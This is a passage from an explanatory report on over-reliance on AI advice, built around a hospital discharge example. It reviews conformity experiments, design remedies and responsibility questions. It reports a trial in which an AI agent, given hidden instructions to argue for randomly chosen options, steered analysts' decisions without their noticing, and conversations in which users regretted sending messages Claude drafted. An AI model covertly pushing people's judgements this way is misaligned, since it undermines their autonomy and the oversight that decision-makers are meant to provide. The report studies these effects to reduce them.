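Another experiment had a different result. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies of conformity, in which people hear others give the same strange answer before giving their own. In Russia, 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without hearing other answers. The rest first heard answers from either six actors in a video call or what they believed was an AI. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice,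 played by an assistant. For one group it gave only its answer, and for another it added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers they heard went against common moral norms.

The AI with reasons had about as much influence as the six actors, and the AI without reasons had clearly less. The researchers measured this with a score on which lower numbers are supposed to mean more conformity: 1.12 for the group with actors, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. Their definition of the score is confusing because it measures distance from "predicted" answers based on the control group, so a low score ought to mean that people answered much as they would have without pressure. The group with actors supports the researchers' reading, because those participants clearly gave in to pressure and had the lowest score. The scores can't show what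 share of answers changed, and the follow-rate calculation doesn't apply because the AI's answers were fixed in advance and not assigned at random.

Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote it on a private form. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often repeated what the actors had said without believing it. The figure was 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI with reasons changed people's minds, but the matching answers show only that people weren't pretending to agree in order to please the AI. Someone who took the AI's word to save effort would also give the same answer aloud and in writing.

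Both experiments tested advice with and without reasons, yet their results surprisingly disagree. The number of dilemmas seems to be a better explanation than the Russian study's use of advice most people would reject. Unpopular advice alone can't explain the difference, because most people also reject pushing the stranger, and ChatGPT's advice to do it worked well even without reasons. Krügel and colleagues' participants saw one recommendation, from which they could learn little about the adviser. Venerina and colleagues' participants heard a dozen answers that went against common morality. In interviews, people who had heard the AI without reasons called it a "soulless machine" or supposed that its training was unfinished. People who had heard reasons tended to credit it with logic and a knowledge of ethics, although its answers were just as strange.

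This explanation is untested, and other explanations are possible. The Russian groups had only about 41 people each, and the participants lived in a different country and spoke their answers in an observed session instead of clicking through an online survey. The two studies were also three years apart, and people gained experience with chatbots in that time. Repeating the bridge experiment with 12 strange recommendations instead of one would show whether the number matters.

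If it does, a hospital is closer to the Russian study, since its doctors see recommendations every day. Doctors might start ignoring software that kept recommending care homes for patients who were managing well at home. Adding a fluent sentence about the duty to prevent harm might get them to follow the recommendations again, even if those were no better.

### Fifty analysts and an opinionated agent

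Trolley problems are unfamiliar, and nobody in these studies had to defend an answer to a colleague. Professionals doing their own kind of work might be harder to sway. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tested this in a trial published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

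Herdagdelen and colleagues asked 50 people trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory service for farms in a fictional cooperative. Each worked with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. On the way they had to make four analytical decisions. Both options were defensible each time, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

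| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjusting for differences in their levels, or comparing their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out, or discontinue it |

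These were judgement calls in data analysis, not moral dilemmas, but some of them affect whose interests count. For example, weighting every farm equally gives a smallholder as much influence on the result as a large estate, while weighting farms by production gives the estate more.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants suspected that someone had chosen the agent's opinions.

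On the four analytical decisions, participants took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time. Because a coin flip set the agent's preference, the difference between these figures is the agent's effect on choices, 72 percentage points. On the final recommendation, the coin flip had a much smaller direct effect of 17 points, which might have been due to chance (p = .069).

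That smaller figure is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone. Guessing the more common recommendation every time would have been right for 61%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone who has accepted a way of measuring yield and a way of comparing farms may find that only one recommendation makes sense given the results. A discharge system could have the same effect without recommending a destination, if it helped the doctor decide which falls count as serious and how many months to look ahead.

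Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference on 77% of the decisions before the participant had taken a side. On 39% of them, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Following a colleague's suggestion on a question one hasn't thought about is ordinary, so the participants who already had a view are more informative. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

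Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately but gave the agent little credit for them. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A little over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. If a hospital asked its doctors to record their reasons for each discharge, their explanations might seem thoughtful but repeat the software's arguments.

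The agent influenced the analysts, but it also helped them avoid errors. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An agent that didn't take sides could have given the same help, and an analyst can write better code and still measure the wrong thing. According to the same report, experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

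Some features of the trial probably made the agent more influential than usual. The researchers had told it to argue for one side, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. However, an agent without hidden instructions isn't neutral either. When the researchers let it choose for itself, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Unlike a coin flip, an agent with a consistent preference would push different analysts in the same direction.

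### Deferring and being persuaded

A doctor defers if she chooses the care home because the software recommended it. She is persuaded if the software points out that staff would find the patient quickly after a fall, and she chooses the home because she judges that this matters more than the patient's kitchen. In a study with random assignment, both doctors count as following the advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that their trial doesn't show whether the analysts were persuaded or deferred. Repeating the agent's arguments fits both explanations, since people who defer also have to give reasons.

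Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two:

- **Weaker reasons.** Researchers could keep the recommendation and replace its good argument with a poor one, such as that the care home has a bigger car park. Doctors who respond to arguments should follow it less often. Krügel and colleagues' deletion of the reasons was a cruder version of this test, and its result points towards deference, at least for people answering a five-minute survey.
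- **A change in the facts.** Researchers could add that the patient's sister has offered to move in. As the argument from moral understanding suggests, doctors who were persuaded should now see a stronger case for the flat, while those who deferred may not.
- **Revealing the coin flip.** After the doctors have decided, researchers could tell them that chance picked the recommendation and let them choose again. If the follow rate fell from 86% to 56%, the effect would fall from 72 points to 12, and most of it would have rested on trust in the software.
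- **The case for the other side.** Researchers could show every doctor the best arguments for both options, along with a randomly chosen recommendation. If the recommendation still moves choices, one-sided information can't be the whole explanation.

None of these tests is conclusive. Some doctors would stick to their first choice after learning about the coin flip because they wouldn't want to look inconsistent, which would make deference seem rarer than it is. Others who were persuaded rather than deferring might reconsider because they realised they had heard only one side, which would make deference seem more common than it is. Adding a group that learns about the coin flip before deciding would help with the first problem. Turner, who writes about data science, holds himself to an informal version of these tests. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain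 how its conclusions might change if he had made different choices.

A coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, so analysts with the same data heard honest cases for opposite options. Even if good arguments had persuaded all of them, the trial would be troubling, because chance decided which arguments each analyst heard. KIberblick notes that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A doctor could check every sentence such a system produced, find nothing wrong and still reach the conclusion that chance had picked for her.

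How much this matters depends on the decision. If the flat and the care home are on a par for the patient, and she has no commitment that favours either, following a suggestion isn't irrational, though on Chang's account she has drifted. But if she has strong views and nobody has asked about them, a persuasive case for the care home can settle the matter before she has a chance to express them.

### From judgements to actions

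These experiments show that advice can change what people say within minutes, but not how long the change lasts. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons may change attitudes beyond the conversation, but their evidence is a private form that participants completed straight after answering aloud. A follow-up a month later, with new dilemmas and no adviser, would be a better test. The decisions also had no real consequences, since the choice to push a stranger off a bridge was hypothetical and the analysts' recommendations went to a fictional cooperative.

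Records of people's conversations with Claude provide some evidence about real actions. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could lead users to beliefs, values or actions that weren't really their own. A Claude model rated the conversations, and Anthropic checked its ratings against human ones. About 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, for example because Claude told the user what to put first in a relationship. Milder cases made up around 1 in 70. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in those about health.

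In a smaller number of conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude gave them. Some sent messages it had drafted to partners or relatives, and later wrote that they regretted it. Users had usually asked for these messages and accepted them with little resistance. Users rated exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. A hospital might therefore get very different ratings of a recommendation from doctors on the day they accept it than from patients three months later.

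These records show that people sometimes act on advice about personal matters, but not how often the advice changes what they do. Nobody assigned the advice at random, so a user who sent an angry message to his brother might have sent a worse one without help. Claude's users also asked for its opinion, whereas a doctor would see the discharge software's recommendation whether she wanted it or not. To measure the effect on real decisions, a hospital could randomly vary something harmless, such as which option's advantages the screen lists first, and record where the patients go to live.

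## Designs that make users think before they accept

Advice can change people's judgements without their noticing, so telling a doctor to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage users to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Cognitive forcing, a remedy of the first kind, is an interface step meant to make users think before they can accept advice, such as having to record their own answer first. Doctors used similar steps before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

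### The 2021 experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

In some versions, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing versions made participants record an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table combines these three because the researchers found no reliable difference between them.

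| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on the ingredient to remove | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed it on both choices | | 30% | 26% |
| All meals: found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing users to think before accepting the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on the AI by 16 percentage points for the first choice in the decision. Over-reliance for the complete decision fell by 4 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice still did best.

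Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. With immediate advice, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was correct:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

The same calculation for forcing gives about 67%. People may therefore have resisted more bad advice partly by resisting more advice of every kind.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. They also tended to do best on meals where the advice was wrong when using the versions they liked and trusted least. This is the evidence for the common claim that users dislike the designs that work. But on average, forcing lowered ratings of trust and willingness to use the system only slightly, and those differences could be due to chance.

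Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Among high scorers, forcing cut over-reliance on the first choice from 77% to 57%. The drop from 50% to 37% among low scorers was not statistically reliable. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like thinking, but both groups found the right ingredient far more often with forcing. The high scorers were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing versions less.

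### Recording an answer first

A doctor who writes down a view before seeing the software's advice has something to compare it with. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 398 people, who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. One group could ask a chatbot for text from the start. Another group began with a chatbot that only tutored them, and could ask for text once their draft contained a position and a supporting claim.

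The second group spent 4.8 minutes longer writing, but 4.8 minutes less on a later task, checking eight AI-written passages for errors without help, so their total time was the same as the first group's. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the first group. They were not reliably better at telling sound passages from flawed ones.

Their essays also contained fewer counterclaims than those of people who had the full chatbot from the start. Someone who has written down a position may begin to defend it. That matters for the 84-year-old patient because hospital staff already tend to put their own view of safety above a patient's wishes. If the doctor's first entry is "care home", it could anchor the doctor much as a recommendation would, so the screen should label the entry as provisional.

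Users can benefit from AI even when they don't answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which AI improved diagnosis, compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

### Making users wait or ask

A delay is easy to build and takes little time. A 30-second wait for each of eight patients adds four minutes to a doctor's morning. But users may do something else while they wait. Su and colleagues gave a third group the text-writing chatbot after the same delays as people in the second group, regardless of what they had written by then. Of the 60 people in the third group whose chatbot unlocked, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting claim when it did, including 16 who had written nothing.

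Even so, the delay seemed to bring some of the same benefits. This group copied about as little AI text as the people who had to write first, but took almost three minutes longer to check the passages. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited this third group later, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without getting the full chatbot, some because of a timer fault.

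Giving advice only on request works if people sometimes choose not to ask. In the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult an AI did so for most questions, and this left them much less willing to say "I don't know". A doctor with a "show recommendation" button may likewise press it for every patient.

### Requiring a written reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested requiring students to give written reasons for their decisions in a university data science course. Students drafted a proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, four of which were deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason for every decision.

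Among the 129 students in these two groups, those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. Those who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% against 81%), though that difference could be chance. This is a better result than in 2021, because the students became more selective without becoming more sceptical of suggestions in general.

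Extra clicks did not have this effect. Of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything at once and 16% of those who gave written reasons.

The poorly designed discharge screen required a reason only for overriding the recommendation. This design required the students to justify agreeing as well, so agreeing was no easier than disagreeing.

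The main drawback was the extra time. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time was 297 seconds when students gave reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. The experiment can't show whether giving reasons helped or only the time spent on them. Asking for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a much higher share than students would normally see.

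Many students gave weak reasons for their decisions. Students accepted flawed suggestions as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Others made the right decision for a poor reason. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the false theory, 18 objected only that it didn't fit their argument, while 14 noticed that it might be factually wrong. Students who recognised the problem often relied on what they already knew. Similarly, a doctor has to know that the patient has neighbours to write about them.

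### Questioning the user's choice

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that questions a medical expert instead of making recommendations. Once the expert has a plan, the software points to data that fit it less well or to counterarguments. If a doctor plans to send a patient to a care home, it might ask, "The notes mention that she fell from a chair. Does that change her risk at home?" A reflection machine is meant to improve this one decision rather than the user's moral reasoning in general, which is the aim of a Socratic assistant.

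Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) sort possible questions for clinical decisions into types in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*. They discussed the taxonomy briefly with two medical and three educational researchers, which gave them useful feedback but doesn't show that the questions improve decisions.

Tests of similar questions have had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that made users reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen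 if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues call this the most effective design. But that group did reliably better only than the group asked the what-if question, not the group asked no question. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions question was linked to less accurate feedback than no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the group asked it missed the most errors. *Who Does What?* (2026) also notes findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. A hospital should therefore test its questions before relying on them.

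Some systems ask questions about personal decisions, which are closer to a value conflict. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a chatbot that alternates between exploring kinds of thought the user has neglected and going deeper into those already mentioned, but it redirects the conversation without telling the user. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) changes the chatbot to show the user the pattern it has found, ask what the user makes of it, and let the user choose what to explore next. On the ward it might say, "You have mentioned falls four times and her daily life once. Is that how you see the decision?" The doctor might answer that the patient has already talked about her daily life at length.

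People may welcome help reflecting on a decision without seeing why they need it. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), 40 people discussed a decision with a chatbot before making it. Most liked the support, but their answers afterwards showed little awareness that their reflections might have been narrow.

### Showing the strongest opposing case

A system can present the counterargument instead of asking questions that leave the user to find it. If the doctor chooses the care home, the screen would show the best case for the flat, and vice versa.

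The software has to present the case against whichever option the doctor chooses, even if it would recommend the same option. If it did this only when the doctor disagreed with its recommendation, disagreeing would again take more work than agreeing.

None of the experiments above tested an opposing case separately. The what-if question came closest because it made people imagine an alternative, and its poor result suggests that imagining one isn't enough. A well-written opposing case could also be too persuasive. If doctors change their minds whichever option they start with, they are deferring to the last thing they read.

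### Practising on deliberate errors

A hospital could also train doctors on invented patients, including some wrong forecasts and revealing the errors afterwards. Doctors who accepted a wrong forecast might then check more carefully. The training succeeds only if they reject more wrong forecasts without also rejecting more correct ones, so the set has to include plenty of both.

The evidence is limited. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computing students, answered questions about short videos before inspecting an AI's answers. For 13 of them, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the AI's answers. Those participants were less willing to hand a similar task to the AI, with odds about a sixth as high. But they were few, the researchers did not assign them at random,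 and the study measured what people intended to do, not whether they caught errors. Willingness to delegate also rose slightly with each task, so caution may wear off.

The evidence on exposing users to AI errors is mixed. The recruiters described earlier worked more carefully with deliberately imperfect AI, but in Beck and colleagues' study of emissions figures, it made no difference whether the first three figures were right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. Training probably works better alongside those steps than in place of them.

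When a case involves a value conflict, trainers should plant errors in the information the AI presents, not in its verdict. For example, the AI could count a fall twice or leave the patient's wish to go home out of its summary. A trainer can check whether the doctor noticed either error.

### When explanations help

Explanations can increase over-reliance, because people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without checking its content. In Chiatti and colleagues' study, participants who could inspect and edit a diagram of the AI's interpretation of the video were much more willing to delegate, though this result is also exploratory.

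The effort needed to check the AI's answer seems to be what matters. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the answer was easy relative to solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the same condition as making it easier or more worthwhile to check the advice than to trust it. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but solving it may take them half an hour.

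Suppose again that the software has counted the patient's fall twice, raising her forecast from 20% to 30%. An explanation that lists "two falls: ambulance record, 3 March; emergency department record, 3 March" lets the doctor see in seconds a mistake that might take five minutes to find in the full notes. But if the explanation for recommending the care home is that "safety outweighs freedom", the doctor can only check whether that is true for this patient by doing the same work as deciding without the software. Explanations therefore help the doctor check the forecast more than the value judgement.

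Even a checkable explanation can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

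Citations therefore gained 43 points in the good cases and lost 57 in the bad ones. If *p* is the share of these disagreements in which the model is right, citations help when

0.43*p* > 0.57(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.57

If a hospital's model is right in 80% of such disagreements, citations would help overall but make each remaining error harder to stop. The figures compare answers with and without supporting citations, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the gap.

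*Is That Clear?* reports the opposite result from another study, in which sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both results could be true, because anyone who opens a source that contradicts the answer can see the error, but a source that appears to support a wrong answer misleads even a careful reader. The same paper reports that explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which on a ward could mean fewer questions to the patient.

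### One discharge decision from start to finish

The discharge software could combine several of these remedies:

1. The doctor sees the notes, the fall forecast and the patient's own words, but no flag or recommendation. The doctor records a provisional view and the value behind it: "Care home. Safety: she lives alone and nobody would find her."
2. The software flags the conflict between her freedom and her safety. It shows the best case for each option and asks what is missing.
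3. The doctor talks to the patient. She explains that she fell while standing on a chair to reach a shelf, and says she would accept a daily carer.
4. The doctor confirms or changes the view and says why: "Home with a daily carer. The shelf can be lowered, and she would rather risk a fall than leave her neighbours."

Step 1 should show the forecast and the patient's words together, because seeing the fall risk alone would push the user's initial view towards the care home.

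The hospital can see from this record that the doctor changed course because of something the patient said. Without the first entry, it would know only that she went home. Many such records would also show a doctor's habits. A doctor who names safety as the main value for 95 of 100 patients may be applying a personal rule instead of asking each patient.

Suppose that in 100 flagged cases, doctors first choose the care home for 70 patients and the patient's own home for 30. After the later steps, they change 20 of the 70 to home and 2 of the 30 to the care home, so the steps have clearly moved decisions towards home. Doctors may have been overlooking what patients wanted, or the software may write more persuasively about living at home than about the care home. To separate these explanations, the hospital could have someone rewrite the software's arguments and see whether the pattern changes.

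If nobody ever changes their view, the doctors may have thought carefully from the start or may be filling in boxes. Each step can become a formality:

| Step | How a hurried doctor could get through it | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Type "care home, safety" for everyone | Whether entries repeat from patient to patient |
| Conflict and both cases | Scroll past them | Whether doctors notice a missing value in a training case |
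| Conversation | Write "discussed with patient" | What a sample of patients remember being asked |
| Final reason | Copy a sentence from the screen | Whether the reason includes a fact that only the patient could have supplied |

Checking the user's final reason is especially important because most analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices. No check is foolproof, though. A doctor could ask a chatbot to write a varied, thoughtful reason for each patient, which would make the record look better than the decisions were.

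### What researchers have tested on value conflicts

The evidence that cognitive forcing or written reasons reduce over-reliance comes from tasks with a right answer, such as finding the carbohydrate in a meal or spotting a flawed suggestion. Su and colleagues used an essay on the four-day week, which has no correct position, but they measured effort and copied text, not whether the writers' positions became more their own. The chatbots for personal decisions deal with real choices between values, but the study of 40 people doesn't show that anyone decided better.

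The hospital could use the randomly chosen recommendations from the previous section to properly test whether doctors depend less on a recommendation when they record a view and a value first. Suppose the recommendations shift doctors' choices by 30 percentage points. If the shift is only 10 points among the half of doctors told to record a view and a value, the step has made them less dependent on the recommendation.

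They might also have stopped paying attention to anything on the screen. To check, the hospital could tell some of them about the sister's offer to move in and see whether they respond to it.

### When the effort is worth imposing

If the written steps take four minutes per patient, they would take about 67 hours for 1,000 discharges. This excludes the conversation, which the doctor owes the patient anyway. If the software requires the steps only when it flags a conflict, the earlier detector with 145 alarms would reduce the total to 580 minutes, just under 10 hours. If the steps lead to a better decision for 5 of the 45 patients who are correctly flagged, each improvement takes 116 minutes of doctors' time. Nearly two hours is well worth spending when the decision determines whether a patient can keep her home, but it is too long for a choice between a morning and an afternoon appointment.

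This favours using the steps selectively. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends adding friction at critical decision points, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the strongest forms for the few cases where they would substantially improve the decision. But patients whose conflicts the detector misses would get no extra thought, so the hospital should also apply the steps to a small random sample of unflagged patients.

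How often a design makes users think also matters. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI that deliberately made its ideas harder to use, describes "friction fatigue", although one participant called the friction "liberating". But *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) warns that people who rarely have to reflect on values may become distracted or lose the motivation to reflect.

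Time pressure changes which steps make sense. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who were short of time wrote better essays if they had a language model from the start, while people with enough time tended to do better if they first worked alone. A doctor in an emergency may therefore do best to see the advice immediately. But Rosbach and colleagues found signs that wrong advice leads to larger errors under time pressure, so dropping the steps is also risky.

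A discharge is rarely an emergency. If the ward is too busy for the doctor to think about the case today, the patient can often stay another night, though staying in hospital has risks and someone else may need the bed. The decision also needs more care if it is hard to undo. A two-week trial in the care home while the patient keeps her flat leaves time to correct a mistake, so a short written reason may be enough. If she is about to give up the flat, the doctor should go through every step.

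## Responsibility, authority and the law

Suppose the doctor goes through every step, the 84-year-old patient goes home with a daily carer, and three weeks later she falls and breaks a hip. Her daughter and the hospital will ask the doctor to explain the decision, because the doctor signed the plan. Whether they can also fairly blame the doctor depends on the conditions under which the doctor made it.

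### What fair responsibility requires

It is fair to hold users responsible for how they settled a value conflict if they knew about the conflict, had time to consider it, were competent to judge it, had a real alternative, and could reject the software's output without penalty.

The doctor knows of the conflict if the screen or the notes show that the patient wants to go home. If the software left her wish out, the doctor has an excuse only if there was no good reason to look further. A doctor who never asks patients where they want to live is responsible for not knowing.

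In the earlier examples, checking a forecast against the notes took five minutes and the written steps took four. A hospital that allows ten minutes for each discharge therefore leaves one minute for talking to the patient. The doctor could run over for one patient, but not for all eight.

The doctor's training makes them more competent to judge fractures than daily life in a care home, and it may not cover the software at all. The doctor can ask the patient or a social worker about care homes, but depends on the hospital to explain what counts as a serious fall in the forecast.

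If no carer is free, the doctor has to choose among the care home, the flat without help, and more days in hospital. The doctor is responsible for choosing well among these, but whoever decided how many carers to employ is responsible for the fact that the flat with help isn't an option.

The last condition can fail even if the screen has a working override button. Suppose the software recommends the care home for ten patients like this one, but all ten understand the risk and want to go home, and the doctor agrees. At a 30% risk, about three of them will have a serious fall. If the hospital investigates every fall that follows an override but none that follows an accepted recommendation, the doctor can expect about three investigations for respecting the patients' wishes and none if she accepts the software's recommendations instead.

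These conditions can be partly met, so a doctor who was rushed may still deserve part of the blame. When a condition is not fully met, some of the responsibility moves to whoever caused the failure, such as the supplier that left out the patient's wish or the manager who set the timetable.

### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that keeps learning can fully predict what it will do. If it then causes harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

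The discharge software could produce a gap of this kind. Suppose it learns from past discharges to treat living near friends as unimportant. Its makers didn't foresee this, the hospital's tests didn't reveal it, and the doctor can't see it on the screen. The gap is only partial, though, because the makers knew that the software would learn things they couldn't predict, and the hospital chose to use it anyway. They can answer for that choice, and for how hard they looked for problems, even if they can't answer for this particular error.

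Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly from the autopilot.

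A hospital can turn a responsibility gap into a crumple zone by requiring a doctor's signature. If the software counted a fall twice and the doctor had no time to check, the hospital can still report that a doctor approved the plan. The doctor can then be blamed, but the patient is no better protected. Danaher's argument that some gaps are welcome is stronger here, because admitting the gap at least avoids punishing the wrong person.

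### The board's goals and the doctor's patients

Tschiatschek and colleagues relate their strategic decision-maker (here the hospital board) and practical decision-maker (the doctor) to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts for another but has different information and priorities.

If the doctor can override anything, the board has no control over which goals its software serves. Even a small allowance for overrides can lead the board to choose the wrong program. Suppose a hospital can expect 100 readmissions a year with program A and 105 with program B, according to tests that assume doctors always follow the recommendations. Doctors find A's recommendations harsh and override some, which raises readmissions to 110, but they follow all of B's. A board that looked only at the tests would buy A to reduce readmissions and end up with five more a year than with B.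 Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the program that performs best under the worst overrides the rules allow.

An experiment with data on Boston house prices illustrated the problem. A model predicted whether homes in an area were expensive, while two weights set how strongly it had to avoid favouring areas by racial make-up or by property tax. If an overseer could change 1% of the decisions, the results were compatible with a wide range of other weights. The overseers were simulated, and in a related test the models were right only 45% to 55% of the time, about as often as guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a few overrides could make an organisation's values hard to infer from its decisions, but not how large this effect would be with real doctors.

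Good decisions about individuals can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose one doctor sends 80% of patients home and another sends 40%, and each applies the same rate to patients from the north and south of the city. The first doctor has 80 patients from the north and 20 from the south, and the second has the reverse. Across the hospital, 72 of the 100 northern patients go home but only 48 of the 100 southern ones. Neither doctor could see this from their own ward, so the hospital has to show them the overall figures.

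Tschiatschek and colleagues want organisations to tell front-line staff which values the software should serve, set limits on overrides, and review the reasons when someone overrides often. Disclosing the values helps doctors, who can't take responsibility for a goal that nobody has told them about. Reviewing frequent overrides could become a penalty that makes it safer for doctors to defer to the software. A hospital could reduce that risk by also reviewing doctors who never override.

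### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and made two objections. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, instead of showing that the software is fit for use.

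Defenders of oversight can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from bad designs, and that better ones, such as requiring written reasons, have made users more selective. The law also doesn't have to rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the EU AI Act's other requirements for risky systems, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant especially to address the risks that remain despite these requirements.

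The reply only partly answers Green's first objection, since even users who had to give reasons accepted a lot of bad advice. It also doesn't settle who should have to prove that the oversight works. Green proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and then submit that justification to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this move from human to institutional oversight promising. Green's proposal would suit the discharge software, because the board would have to defend its risk threshold in public before any doctor had to work with it.

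Green was mainly concerned with people who are supposed to catch an algorithm's mistakes. A doctor who settles a value conflict with a patient has a different job, and more accurate software can't make that job unnecessary. But Green's second objection applies even more strongly to the doctor's job. If the hospital's threshold determines the outcome in practice, the doctor's signature makes the hospital's policy look like a decision about the individual patient.

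### What Article 14 demands

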